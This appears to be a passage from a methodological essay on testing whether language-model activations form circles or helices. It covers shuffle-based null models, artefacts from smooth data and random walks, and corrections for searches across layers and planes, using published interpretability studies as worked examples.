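One hypothesis was that the genes form loops. Loops were significant against the first null model in 11 of 12 layers in lung tissue and in all 12 layers in two other datasets, but none of 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant. Rewiring destroys the information about which genes are neighbours, and the rewired graphs had comparable loops. The result therefore gives no evidence that the particular neighbours matter, although Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours.

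Like the unit-digit shuffle, the matched null model exchanges labels only between similar items. Kendiukhov had found that diffusion distance, which measures how easily a random walk gets from one gene to another, identified regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance. The gain in AUROC, the probability that a regulatory pair outranks a non-regulatory one, was 0.017. Genes that are active together tend to lie close together whether or not one regulates the other. Once the null model allowed for this, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

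About 27 of the 141 hypotheses passed their first null model, and fewer than 15 passed the final, strictest comparison. In that comparison, the overall signal exceeded the threshold in only three of nine combinations of tissue and test set, and the support was concentrated in immune tissue. The hypotheses that passed still need to be confirmed on new data, because the system chose later hypotheses after seeing earlier results.

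Kendiukhov's null models can be roughly ranked from weak to strong, but null models can't always be ranked this way. For integers evenly spaced along a straight line, the free shuffle was the harder test to pass. A researcher therefore has to choose a shuffle by the rival explanation it holds fixed, such as digit count, token frequency or position on a number line.

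## Conversation turns and text positions: when the index is smooth

A conversation alternates between user and assistant, so a language model might track its place in the exchange by rotating a vector through a plane. A researcher tested this on a small 16-layer Llama model and concluded that the model most likely represents turns as a helix. The researcher found nothing when repeating the analysis on activations in scrambled order. But scrambling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring positions, so a straight line would pass this control, as would many other smooth curves.

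### A helix across conversation turns

The model wrote 50 conversations on varied topics, producing both the user's and the assistant's turns. Each conversation had five rounds, each made up of one user turn and the assistant's reply. The researcher assigned each token a phase based on its position in the round, rising evenly from 0 to 0.5 across the user's turn and from 0.5 to 1 across the assistant's. The researcher also recorded the activations at layers 7 to 13.

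The researcher then trained one probe to predict the phase itself, which works well if the model represents the phase along a straight line, and another to predict the phase's cosine and sine. On a held-out fifth of the tokens, the two probes did about equally well, as they would for a helix, which contains both a line and a circle.

Equal scores are weak evidence here because the assistant's replies are much longer than the user's questions, so most tokens have phases between 0.5 and 1. Over that half of the circle, the cosine is almost a straight line. The table gives the R² each probe would reach without noise if the phases were evenly spread.

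| What the activations contain | Linear probe, whole round | Circular probe, whole round | Linear probe, assistant's turn | Circular probe, assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase along a straight line | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Phase around a circle | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Only whose turn it is | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

Among the assistant's tokens, a line alone or a circle alone would give two similar scores. The researcher did rule out the last row, because the predicted phase rose smoothly within the assistant's turns.

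If the held-out tokens were a random fifth, most of them had near-identical neighbours in the training set, so holding out whole conversations would be a stricter test.

To find the plane of rotation, the researcher searched the principal components of each layer.

1. Resample each round so that the samples cover the phase evenly, and take the Fourier transform of every component within the round.
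2. Average the complex results over all rounds. A component gets a large average if it completes one wave per round with the same timing each time.
3. Score each pair of components by multiplying their two averages by a factor that favours waves a quarter of a cycle apart, since two waves in step trace a line.

The best pair, at layer 12, scored about 35,000. Its points formed a noisy colour wheel when coloured by phase, while the top two components of that layer did not. For the control, the researcher shuffled the activations by row, left the turn structure unchanged, and repeated the search to keep the comparison fair. The best scrambled pair at layer 12 scored far lower, and its plot looked like noise.

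Averaging over rounds also helps, because drift unrelated to the turns would mostly cancel over 250 rounds. The result is therefore decent evidence that these components follow the turns. It is weak evidence for a circle, because two ordinary linear features could produce the same colour wheel. For example, one component might track whose turn it is, while another rises during the reply and falls back during the next question. Their waves would be a quarter of a cycle apart, so together they would form a colour wheel. The researcher also suggested that the analysis might have picked up Llama's position encoding, which rotates parts of its internal vectors by angles proportional to a token's place in the text.

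### The score of a straight line

Take the simplest smooth arrangement, n evenly spaced points on a straight line, and fit a circle that makes k turns over the n labels. With y(a) = a, the fit explains a sum of squares of

(2/n) |Σ a e^(−2πika/n)|² = n / (2 sin²(πk/n))

because the sum inside the bars has size n/(2 sin(πk/n)). The total sum of squares is n(n² − 1)/12, so

R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(πk/n))

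For 100 points and one turn, R² is 0.61, while the average over shuffled labels is 2/99, or 0.02. If shuffles behave like random rotations, about one shuffle in 5 × 10¹⁹ would give an R² that high. A researcher who ran 999 shuffles would report p = 0.001 for a circle, even though the activations contain no circle. The fitted curve is again a flattened ellipse.

A random walk, in which each point is the previous one plus a random step, gets the same score as a line. As in the weekday calculation, R² depends only on the sum of squared distances between points at each separation around the cycle. On a line of n points, n − d of the pairs at separation d lie d units apart, and the other d pairs lie n − d units apart, so their squared distances sum to nd(n − d). In a random walk with unit steps, the expected squared distance equals the number of steps, so the expected sum is 2d(n − d). The two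 sums are proportional at every separation, so the formula for the line also applies to a random walk with enough dimensions to keep the squared distances near their expected values.

The next table adds two intermediate cases, both first-order autoregressive, or AR(1), processes, in which the correlation between points falls by a constant factor with each step along the index. The scores are ratios of expected values for 100 points.

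| Arrangement of 100 points | R², one turn | R², ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the labels | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| AR(1), neighbours correlated at 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.035 |
| AR(1), neighbours correlated at 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.014 |
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Straight line | 0.61 | 0.006 |

A circle that makes ten turns over 100 integers has a period of 10. A line or a random walk changes too slowly to fit such short waves, and it scores below chance at six or more turns. The short periods in GPT-J's number helix are therefore less affected by this problem than its period of 100, which makes a single turn. Points that resemble only their nearest few neighbours can still raise the score at ten turns.

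Adding a linear term to the regression removes a straight-line trend but not a bend. If the points follow a gently bending curve, what remains is mostly the bend, which is roughly a parabola, and a one-turn circle explains 90/π⁴, or 92 per cent, of a parabola's variance. The Freedman–Lane procedure with the label as a nuisance variable would then detect a circle when the points form only an arc, because it shuffles residuals that still vary smoothly.

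### Horseshoes, random walks and ripples

Statisticians have long known that ordered data can produce curves like these. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, compared the votes of 401 members of the United States House of Representatives on 669 roll calls in 2005. They applied multidimensional scaling, which places points on a map so that the distances between them approximate given dissimilarities. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

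Their explanation starts from a model in which a party's members are evenly spaced along a line from left to right. Exact distances would reproduce the line, but the researchers replaced each distance d with 1 − exp(−d) to give less weight to large distances, which they considered less meaningful. Along the line, the map's first axis then follows a little over half a cycle of a sine wave, and the second follows about one cycle of a cosine. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe. The order along the horseshoe matches the members' order on the line, but the bend comes from transforming the distances.

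The horseshoe depends more on the order than on the exact wave shapes. Diaconis and colleagues add that their dissimilarity matrix belongs to a class, called totally positive, whose first axis always rises along the order while the second rises to a single peak and then falls, which always produces a horseshoe.

Principal components of a random walk also produce curves. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that the kth component of a long random walk in many dimensions follows a cosine with k half-cycles and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Two components plotted together therefore trace a Lissajous curve, the figure that two perpendicular oscillations draw. They checked this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found a close match. The steps were independent and random, so loops and variance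 concentrated in a few components can both arise without a periodic process.

Their first component has the same share as the one-turn circle fit, 0.61, but the component follows half a wave along the walk, while the circle fit uses the cosine and sine of a whole wave.

Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a toy example in which every neuron produces the same bell-shaped response, so the responses fill only one dimension. If the neurons were recorded in different sessions, though, each response is slightly early or late, and a shifted bump is approximately the original plus a multiple of its slope. Principal component analysis then finds extra components that look like a series of Fourier waves. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work on such "phantom oscillations",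 Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that dimensionality reduction optimizes particular statistical features of the data, and its results may not match the most intuitive account of the data.

Language models contain curves of this kind too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last line break. The researchers rewrapped a corpus of prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three principal components, and the first six components hold 95 per cent of the variance. By Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula, the first six components of a long random walk would hold 91 per cent,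 so the 95 per cent figure isn't remarkable by itself.

A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues did not conclude that the model stores the count along a line or claim that it has a period. They attribute the twists in the curve to a compromise. Nearby counts should have similar vectors and distant counts unrelated ones, but the vectors have to fit into a few dimensions. Their toy version places 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. After projection into five dimensions, the similarity between two vectors oscillates around zero as they get further apart on the circle, instead of falling to zero and staying there. They call this pattern ringing, and it produces ripples in the curve through the vectors.

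The model nevertheless uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's average vector with another's within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. A shuffled-label test would correctly detect this curve, but the low p-value wouldn't be evidence that the count is periodic.

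### Shifting labels and randomizing phases

A common remedy for smooth data is to shift the labels as a block instead of shuffling them, which keeps most neighbours together. This doesn't work for a circle fit over one full cycle, because every shift fits exactly as well as the true labeling, just as a circle of weekdays fits equally well whichever day starts the week. The p-value is therefore 1 even for a perfect ring.

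A helix fit breaks the tie between shifts, because its linear term has to fit a jump where the shifted labels wrap round from 99 to 0. But a low p-value still doesn't show that the points contain a circle. Points on a straight line, for example, give an R² of 1 with the unshifted labels and less with every other shift, so with 100 labels the p-value is 1/100.

Shifting the labels can give a better null when the index goes through many cycles of unequal length, as the conversation rounds do, because a long shift moves the labels out of step with the turns. Short shifts are still a problem, since moving the labels by ten tokens within a reply of several hundred would change the fit very little. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a test of which corporate actions affect which accounting items, using the accounts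 of 2,901 American firms. Five of the 11 items change slowly, with a typical correlation of 0.83 to 0.93 between one quarter and the next. When the researchers shifted the data in time to make a null distribution, short shifts left part of the real effect in place, and the null scores averaged above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Another approach shifts each coordinate of the activations by its own random amount, or randomizes the phases of its Fourier waves while keeping their amplitudes. Both preserve the smoothness of every coordinate exactly. To see what they do to the score, let cⱼ(m) be the Fourier coefficient of coordinate j at m turns. For a whole number of turns k below n/2, the encoding score is

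R² = 2 Σⱼ |cⱼ(k)|² / Σⱼ Σₘ |cⱼ(m)|²

where m runs from 1 to n − 1. The formula contains only the sizes of the coefficients. A shift by s labels multiplies cⱼ(k) by e^(2πiks/n), which has size 1, and phase randomization changes only the angle of each coefficient. So R² stays the same for every surrogate dataset, and the test returns p = 1 whether the points form a ring, a line or a random walk.

These surrogates are useful only with a score that depends on how the coordinates vary together. One candidate is the roundness of the fitted ellipse, since a straight line gives a completely flat one. In many dimensions, however, random phases produce almost perfect circles. If D coordinates have equal power at the tested period, the squared semi-axes of the ellipse typically differ by about 1/√D of their sum, which is 0.016 for 4,096 coordinates. Shifting each coordinate separately would therefore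 turn a straight line spread over thousands of coordinates into a ring, and a real ring would not score clearly higher than its surrogates. The result also depends on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation to principal components, the line occupies a single coordinate, and shifting that coordinate can't make the line round.

Coordination between coordinates is more informative in some neuroscience recordings. Some brain cells respond to the direction of an animal's head, so the joint activity of many such cells should lie on a ring. Grid cells, which fire in a repeating pattern as an animal moves through space, should produce a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides software that looks for these shapes with persistent homology, which records which holes in a cloud of points persist as the points are joined over growing distances, and compares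 the result with a shuffled control. An animal turns its head irregularly and returns to each direction many times, so shifting one cell's record in time would break its agreement with the others and destroy the ring. With a single activation per label and one pass around the cycle, shifting each coordinate separately only turns one closed curve into another, so a search for holes wouldn't help either.

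### Comparisons that keep the data smooth

For the conversation data, a researcher could swap turn labels between whole conversations, so that each keeps its activations in order but takes the turn boundaries of another, after some adjustment for length. This preserves the similarity between neighbouring tokens and any drift that depends only on position in the text, so it addresses the worry about position encoding. It also treats the 50 conversations, rather than their thousands of tokens, as the independent units. A low p-value would show that the activations follow the actual turns, but not what shape they form.

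The researcher can learn more about the shape from the Fourier transforms already computed for each round. A pure circle has all its power at one wave per round. A signal that rises steadily through each round and resets at the start of the next also has power at two waves, a quarter as much as at one. A signal that tracks whose turn it is, with both turns equally long, has no power at two waves and a ninth as much at three as at one. These ratios apply to the pattern averaged over rounds at evenly spaced phases, and noise would make them less exact.

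When the index runs only once, as with integers or character counts, the researcher can simulate smooth curves that have no period.

1. Choose a simple model of smoothness, such as AR(1), and estimate its correlation from the data.
2. Simulate many curves with that correlation and with the variance spread over the same number of directions as in the activations.
3. Fit the circle to each curve and count how many score at least as high as the real one.

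The model that generates the simulated curves must be too simple to reproduce the circle. If the simulated curves matched the correlation at every distance, they would also match the power at every period, and a real ring would not stand out from them. The number of dimensions also matters, because the score of a random walk stays near 0.61 only when there are many. In two or three dimensions, the score varies widely from one curve to the next.

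The quality of such a test depends on its model. This mattered in research on whether attention switches between objects in a regular rhythm. Many experiments had reported rhythms by shuffling people's responses in time, which tests for any temporal structure, not just rhythms. When AR(1) simulations replaced the shuffles in four published datasets, none of the 11 rhythms previously reported as significant remained so. Critics replied that the new method missed rhythms of realistic size. A later version fitted the model to each participant separately, so that its power grew with the number of participants, and found significant rhythms in all four datasets.

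A simpler check compares the power at the tested period with the power at neighbouring periods. Suppose a ring of period 10 accounts for 5 per cent of the variance in the activations for 100 integers, and a straight line accounts for the rest. The score is 0.056 at ten turns, but only 0.007 at nine and 0.005 at eleven. Smoothness can't produce a spike like that, because the power of a smooth curve changes gradually from one frequency to the next. Differences between digits can produce one, so the unit-digit shuffle is still necessary.

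For a single turn the comparison is much weaker, because centring has already removed the only lower frequency. A straight line has four times as much power at one turn as at two, a parabola has about 16 times as much, and a perfect circle has no power at two turns. No ratio cleanly separates a circle from a bend. More labels would help, because if the integers follow a circle of period 100, those from 100 to 199 should go round it again.

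## Searching clusters, planes and layers before the test

Researchers often find a circle only after searching many layers, planes or groups of features. If they search enough places, some fit will look good by chance, and a shuffled-label test of that fit alone will give too low a p-value. To correct for this, they need to repeat the search for every shuffle, but only the parts that used the labels.

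### Finding the calendar circles in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues found their GPT-2 circles with a sparse autoencoder, whose features are the directions it uses to rebuild activations. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a two-dimensional shape with many features that point in similar directions, so they searched for clusters of such features.

1. They took the roughly 25,000 features of an autoencoder for layer 7 and sorted them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them.
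2. For each cluster, they kept only the tokens that activated at least one of its features, and rebuilt each token's activation from that cluster's features alone.
3. They computed the principal components of the rebuilt activations, plotted the first four against each other, and inspected about 500 clusters by eye.

Michaud, one of the paper's authors, said in a forum comment that he plotted only the 500 clusters whose features were most alike, which still meant looking through thousands of panels. Most clusters had no obvious structure, but he listed twelve as possibly interesting, including those for the days, the months, the years of a century, sums of money, political parties and the difference between "left" and "right".

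The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster responds. That strength sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. For their figures, the researchers picked the components that showed the circle most clearly.

They also searched Mistral 7B, using an autoencoder with 65,536 features and a simpler clustering method. They inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear case.

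A search over four components covers six planes. If the labels are unrelated to the positions, the seven days appear in calendar order around the centre of any one plane with probability 1/360, so the probability of finding that order in at least one of the six planes is at most 6/360, or 0.017. For the twelve months, it is at most 6/19,958,400, or 3 × 10⁻⁷.

These figures cover the planes of a single cluster, which is reasonable for a claim about weekdays because a cluster of money amounts can't show the days in order. But the researchers would presumably have reported any familiar cycle. If all 500 clusters had contained seven labels with a natural cyclic order, about eight planes would have shown that order by chance. Few clusters contain such labels, so that estimate is far too high. Even counting all 500 clusters, though, the probability of finding the months in order by chance would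 be at most 0.00015.

### Ranking clusters without the labels

Engels and colleagues also scored the clusters automatically for irreducibility by combining two measures. A two-dimensional shape is irreducible if it cannot be split into one-dimensional features.

One measure is the mutual information between the two coordinates, or how much knowing one reveals about the other, minimized over rotations of the plane. Independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, score low, while a ring scores high at every rotation. The other measure is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. That share is large if the cluster mixes separate features that are never active together, and small for a ring.

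They averaged both measures over four planes: components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Among the 1,000 clusters, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Combining the measures differently ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' rank depends heavily on the formula.

The ranks are evidence about the clusters' shape but not about calendar order, because the calculation never uses the labels. Swapping the Tuesday and Saturday labels would leave the weekday cluster in 9th place. The top-ranked clusters also include one for the word "such" and one for the token "B", neither of which has a cyclic order.

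### Which choices depend on the labels

A choice that doesn't use the labels gives the same result under every shuffle, so it doesn't need to be repeated for each one. This is true of principal components, clusters formed from the angles between features, and the plane with the most variance. It would also be true of a plane chosen for its high irreducibility.

If a researcher picks components 2 and 3 because the days look orderly there, or picks the layer with the highest R², the search has to be repeated for each shuffle, because another plane or layer might have looked best with scrambled labels. The four periods in the GPT-J helix also have to be chosen again for each shuffle, since Kantamneni and Tegmark chose them partly from a Fourier analysis of the activations in numerical order.

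Some choices use only part of the information in the labels. Gupta and colleagues, for example, looked at the plane that best separates the seven days, which depends on which activations share a day but not on the order of the days. A label-level shuffle only renames the days, so the plane stays the same. We must recompute it after a row-level shuffle, which breaks up the groups.

Selection can also depend on the labels indirectly. For example, a researcher might pick the layer where editing the weekday circle changes the model's answers most, when the edit itself uses a probe fitted to the calendar order.

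It's hard to tell which kind of selection took place for the GPT-2 circles, because anyone looking at the plots could see the shape and the order at the same time. The published plots colour each point by its token, and the interactive ones also show the token on hover.

### Keeping the best score from every shuffle

The maximum statistic accounts for a search over circle fits by comparing the best score on the unshuffled data with the best score from each shuffle. Westfall and Young described the method in 1993.

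1. List every layer, plane and period in the search. Fit a circle in each place with the true labels, and record the highest R².
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels everywhere.
3. Refit every circle and record the highest R², wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build a null distribution of maxima.
5. Count the maxima that are at least as high as the true one, and compute the p-value from that count as usual.

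Weekdays have only 360 distinct circular orders, so the test can use all of them instead of a sample. A 32-layer model with one circle fit per layer requires 360 × 32 = 11,520 fits. The p-value is the share of the 360 orders whose best score across layers is at least as high as the calendar order's best.

A Bonferroni correction over 32 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A test on seven weekdays cannot meet this threshold, because there are only 360 distinct orders around the circle and the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/360, or about 0.0028. The maximum statistic leaves that smallest p-value unchanged, because it gives each order a single score, its best over all layers.

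The next table compares the corrected p-values for three artificial 32-layer models. The middle column gives the p-values when a researcher takes the maximum but shuffles the labels separately at each layer.

| Arrangement of the weekdays | Bonferroni | Maximum, separate shuffles | Maximum, shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same perfect calendar ring at every layer | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.0028 |
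| A perfect calendar ring at one layer, equidistant days at the others | 0.089 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| A perfect ring at every layer, each in a different order, one of them the calendar's | 0.089 | 0.085 | 0.089 |

In the first model, separate shuffles give each of the 32 layers an independent chance of matching the true order, so at least one layer has a perfect score in 1 − (359/360)³² = 8.5 per cent of shuffles. With a shared shuffle, either all the layers match the true order or none do. In the third model, 32 different orders each have a perfect score at some layer, so the p-value is 32/360. The maximum statistic is therefore as strict as Bonferroni when a different order scores best at each layer, and much less strict when the same order scores best at all of them.

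The layers of a real model are closer to the first case. After the test, a researcher can also compare each layer's own R² with the shuffled maxima. Any layer whose R² exceeds 95 per cent of them is significant at 0.05, and this comparison already accounts for the search.

The method works best if all the fits have similar null distributions. A weekday circle has a mean shuffled R² of 1/3 at every layer, but the scores spread more widely at layers where the points vary in only a few directions. Most of the high shuffled scores come from those layers, and they can hide a real circle at another layer. The problem is worse in a search over fits with different numbers of terms, because their mean shuffled scores also differ.

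One remedy is to replace each R² with its rank among the 360 orders at that layer, then keep each order's best rank across layers. If the calendar order ranks first at any layer, the p-value is the number of different orders that rank first at one or more layers, divided by 360. The p-value is 0.05 or below if there are at most 18 such orders.

### Layer searches between models

Two 2026 papers apply the maximum statistic to comparisons between neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. To measure this, researchers give pictures to an image model and their captions to a language model, score the similarity of every pair of layers, one from each model, and report the highest score. Deeper models have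 more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be larger even by chance.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this in 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 captioned images. They shuffled the captions among the images 200 to 500 times per comparison, applying each shuffle at every layer and recording the highest similarity it produced. They then rescaled the maximum from the unshuffled data so that zero is the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima and one is perfect similarity. Shuffling individual rows is appropriate here because each image has its own caption.

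The first trial of the method used simulated models whose layers contained only random noise. The highest raw similarity between any pair of layers rose with the number of layers. It still rose when each pair was calibrated separately before taking the maximum, but calibrating the maximum itself removed the increase.

For real models, the effect of calibration depended on the measure of similarity. Linear CKA, which equals the RV coefficient for centred data, compares the overall geometry of two sets of points. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

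The drop in CKA is probably due more to network width than to the layer search. Wider networks, whose activations have more dimensions, get higher scores by chance. Calibration corrects for both effects, but the neighbour scores came from the same layer search and hardly changed. After calibration, all 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure, but the trend with capability weakened.

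In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) used the same calibration with 500 shuffles and also compared 204 pairs of models. They argue that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions: whether a measure is local or global, and whether it uses distances or only records which items are linked. Their global measure of links alone finds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share.

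Calibration lowered these scores, but they still generally rose with model capability, and all 204 pairs were significant. Fewer pairs were significant when You and colleagues also required the linked items to be at similar distances in both models. Under the strictest requirement, 40.2 per cent remained significant for the spanning tree and 89.7 per cent for nearest neighbours.

The maximum statistic corrects for the search across layers within each pair of models, but there are still 204 tests, one for each pair. With 500 shuffles, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.00025, so no pair could pass. Both papers instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Under this procedure, if at least nine pairs reach the smallest attainable p-value, they all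 pass.

### Fixed and rebuilt directions

A researcher who uses the labels to find a plane, and then tests the circle within that plane, has to find the plane again for each shuffle. For example, a circular probe can place seven weekday averages on a perfect ring in calendar order even when they have no calendar structure, provided they vary in six dimensions. If the researcher keeps the probe's plane and shuffles the day names within it, no other order fits as well, so p is 1/360. Refitting the probe for each shuffle raises p to 1, because every order then fits perfectly.

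The same problem affects straight directions, as *The Granularity Axis* shows for its 75 social roles. The paper's axis is the average activation for the 30 roles in the two largest-scale levels minus the average for the 30 roles in the two smallest-scale levels. The averages for the five levels rise along this axis in the expected order.

Along a fixed direction unrelated to the labels, five averages would rise in the right order with probability 1/120. A rebuilt axis makes this order much more likely because it tends to put levels 1 and 2 at one end, level 3 in the middle, and levels 4 and 5 at the other end, whatever the labels mean. Only the order within each pair is left to chance, so in high-dimensional noise the probability of a perfect order approaches 1/4.

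Neither the rank order of the roles nor the separation between levels 4 and 5 was significant in the published tests with the rebuilt axis. Those two levels were already close together, at 22.6 and 23.3 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.5 for level 1.

The permutation tests did support the axis's alignment with the first principal component, which is computed without the labels. The cosine between the two is 0.972 in Qwen3-8B, where 1 would mean the same direction. Some alignment is expected by chance, because the component holds 53 per cent of the variance between roles. By a rough calculation, an axis built from shuffled labels would typically have a cosine of about 0.6 with it.

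### After a search by eye

Nobody can look through thousands of plots again for each of 999 shuffles, but a researcher can replace the visual judgement with a score if the original list of plots is available. For the GPT-2 weekdays, the researcher would fit a circle in all six planes of the weekday cluster for each of the 360 orders, 2,160 fits in total, and keep the best score for each order. The list has to include every plane the original researchers looked at, including any they didn't publish.

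A researcher can also repeat the visual search by preparing 20 complete sets of plots, one with the true day names and 19 with shuffled names, and asking a colleague who hasn't seen the data to pick the set with the clearest calendar order. If the labels are unrelated to the positions, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the true set.

The cleanest solution is a new test with every choice fixed in advance. For example, a researcher could choose the cluster that contains the seven day names in another model, fit a circle with a period of seven days to its second and third components, and compare the score with all 360 orders. With only one fit, the test needs no correction for the earlier search. In Mistral, the weekday circle appeared in the second and third components, as it usually had in GPT-2, but Engels and colleagues again found it by eye, so this result only partly meets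 the requirement of fixing every choice in advance.

*The Granularity Axis* fixed its layers in this way when it moved to larger models. It had used layer 18 in two smaller models with 36 and 32 layers. For the larger models, with 64 and 80 layers, it chose layers 32 and 45, at the same relative depths, before looking at the results.

How much evidence a second test adds depends on how it differs from the first. Engels and colleagues projected activations from their calendar arithmetic prompts onto the plane they had found in Mistral's weekday cluster. The days again formed a circle, so the plane wasn't specific to the text they had searched. But the model and the seven words were the same, so if the words had fallen into calendar order by chance, they would probably have done so again. Testing another layer of the same model has a similar limitation. Testing a different model is better,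 though still not fully independent.

Words outside the original set can also help. In Mistral's weekday cluster, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday. But a word placed at random would land there about one time in seven, and "weekend" might lie close to both days simply because people use it in similar sentences.

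## Dates and months: choosing between a circle and other shapes

A circle can fit the true labeling better than every shuffled one even when the points lie on a line or an arc. To argue for a circle in particular, a researcher also has to fit other shapes and show that they fit worse.

### Fitting several shapes to the same activations

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces supervised multidimensional scaling, a method for comparing how well a circle and other candidate shapes fit the activations. In one task, the prompt names three people who each took a bus on a different date and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the correct person's date, rescaled to run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The activations come from the last token of the prompt.

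1. Compute the ideal distance between every two labels. For a line, this is the difference between the labels. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between their points on a unit circle.
2. Find points in up to three dimensions that have those distances, as nearly as possible.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these points from the activations, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Apply the regression to held-out prompts and compare the predicted distances with the ideal ones.

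The mismatch is the stress S:

S = Σ(predicted distance − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)²

The sums run over pairs of held-out prompts. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. For a circle, step 2 returns the cosine and sine of the label's angle, and the method is the usual decoding fit with a different score. Its advantage is that it accepts any shape a researcher can describe by distances.

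They compared seven candidate shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equidistant clusters. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at its best layer. The last column comes from a separate run in which they shuffled the labels and refitted the winning shape.

| Labels | Best shape | Its score | Straight line | Best shape, labels shuffled |
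|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Season of the date | Clusters | 6.85 | 6.31 | 1.00 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| Date of an event from 1900 to 2000 | Semicircle | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| How often an activity recurs | Logarithmic line | 3.57 | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 6.98 | 6.45 | 0.96 |

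The circle fit dates best in all seven models in Tiblias and colleagues' most extensive comparison. The closest alternatives were the semicircle and the other kind of circle, which measures distance along the arc. The evidence for logarithmic lines is weaker because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically, which the researchers acknowledge might explain the result.

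Shuffling lowered the score sharply for most labels, so the regression can't impose a shape on arbitrary data. The exception is the time of day, where the circle scored 1.21 with the true labels and 0.99 with shuffled ones. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the difference was only 0.07. A circle can therefore beat every other candidate when there is hardly any structure to find. (The activations at the time expression itself, earlier in the prompt, do form a clear circle.)

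### Why the scores are not on one scale

The shuffled scores also differ between shapes. Suppose the predictions are a random cloud of points unrelated to the labels. If the labels are evenly spread and the cloud has the size that gives the best score, −log S is about 1.01 for a circle and 0.55 for a line. This is because stress depends only on distances, and distances between random points in a plane vary less, relative to their average, than distances along a line. A circle therefore scores about 0.46 higher than a line even when the predictions are random. For the time of day, the circle scored 0.49 higher.

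The circle also has an advantage when the fit is good. A small prediction error changes the distance between two points only if it lies along the line that joins them. All of the error in a line fit lies in that direction, but only about half of the error in a plane does. A circle with the same decoding R² as a line therefore has about half the stress, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to its score. For dates, the circle's score was 0.41 to 0.60 higher than the line's in the four instruction-tuned models, which is less than this advantage. These models' activations may therefore predict a date's position on a line at least as accurately, measured by R², as its position on a circle.

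Both fits can succeed at once, as they would on a helix. A circular probe would reach an R² of 0.84 even on a noiseless semicircle.

The comparison is least informative when there are few labels. Once the activations separate the four seasons cleanly, a regression can map them to any four points. The stress for seasons was about 0.001 for clusters and 0.002 for a line, so both fits are almost perfect, and the clusters' lower stress is weak evidence that the model keeps the seasons equally far apart. In another task, with only two labels (warm and cold months), six of the seven shapes tied exactly. The circle failed because the labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point.

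Tiblias and colleagues noticed that the shapes' scores were often close, and repeated cross-validation usually couldn't separate the winner from the next two or three. They therefore drew 500 bootstrap samples, each a random selection of the same prompts with repeats allowed, and ranked the shapes in each. The winner then differed significantly from all the other shapes in every task except the two-label one. But bootstrap samples reuse the same observations, so if a test treats them as independent, even a tiny difference will become significant once the researcher draws enough samples. The agreement between model families is better evidence than these tests.

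For a joint fit to an activity's length and starting date, they compared true and shuffled labels with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and obtained p = 0.031 in all three models. This equals 1/32, the smallest one-sided value the test can give for five pairs, so the pairs presumably come from the five folds of a cross-validation.

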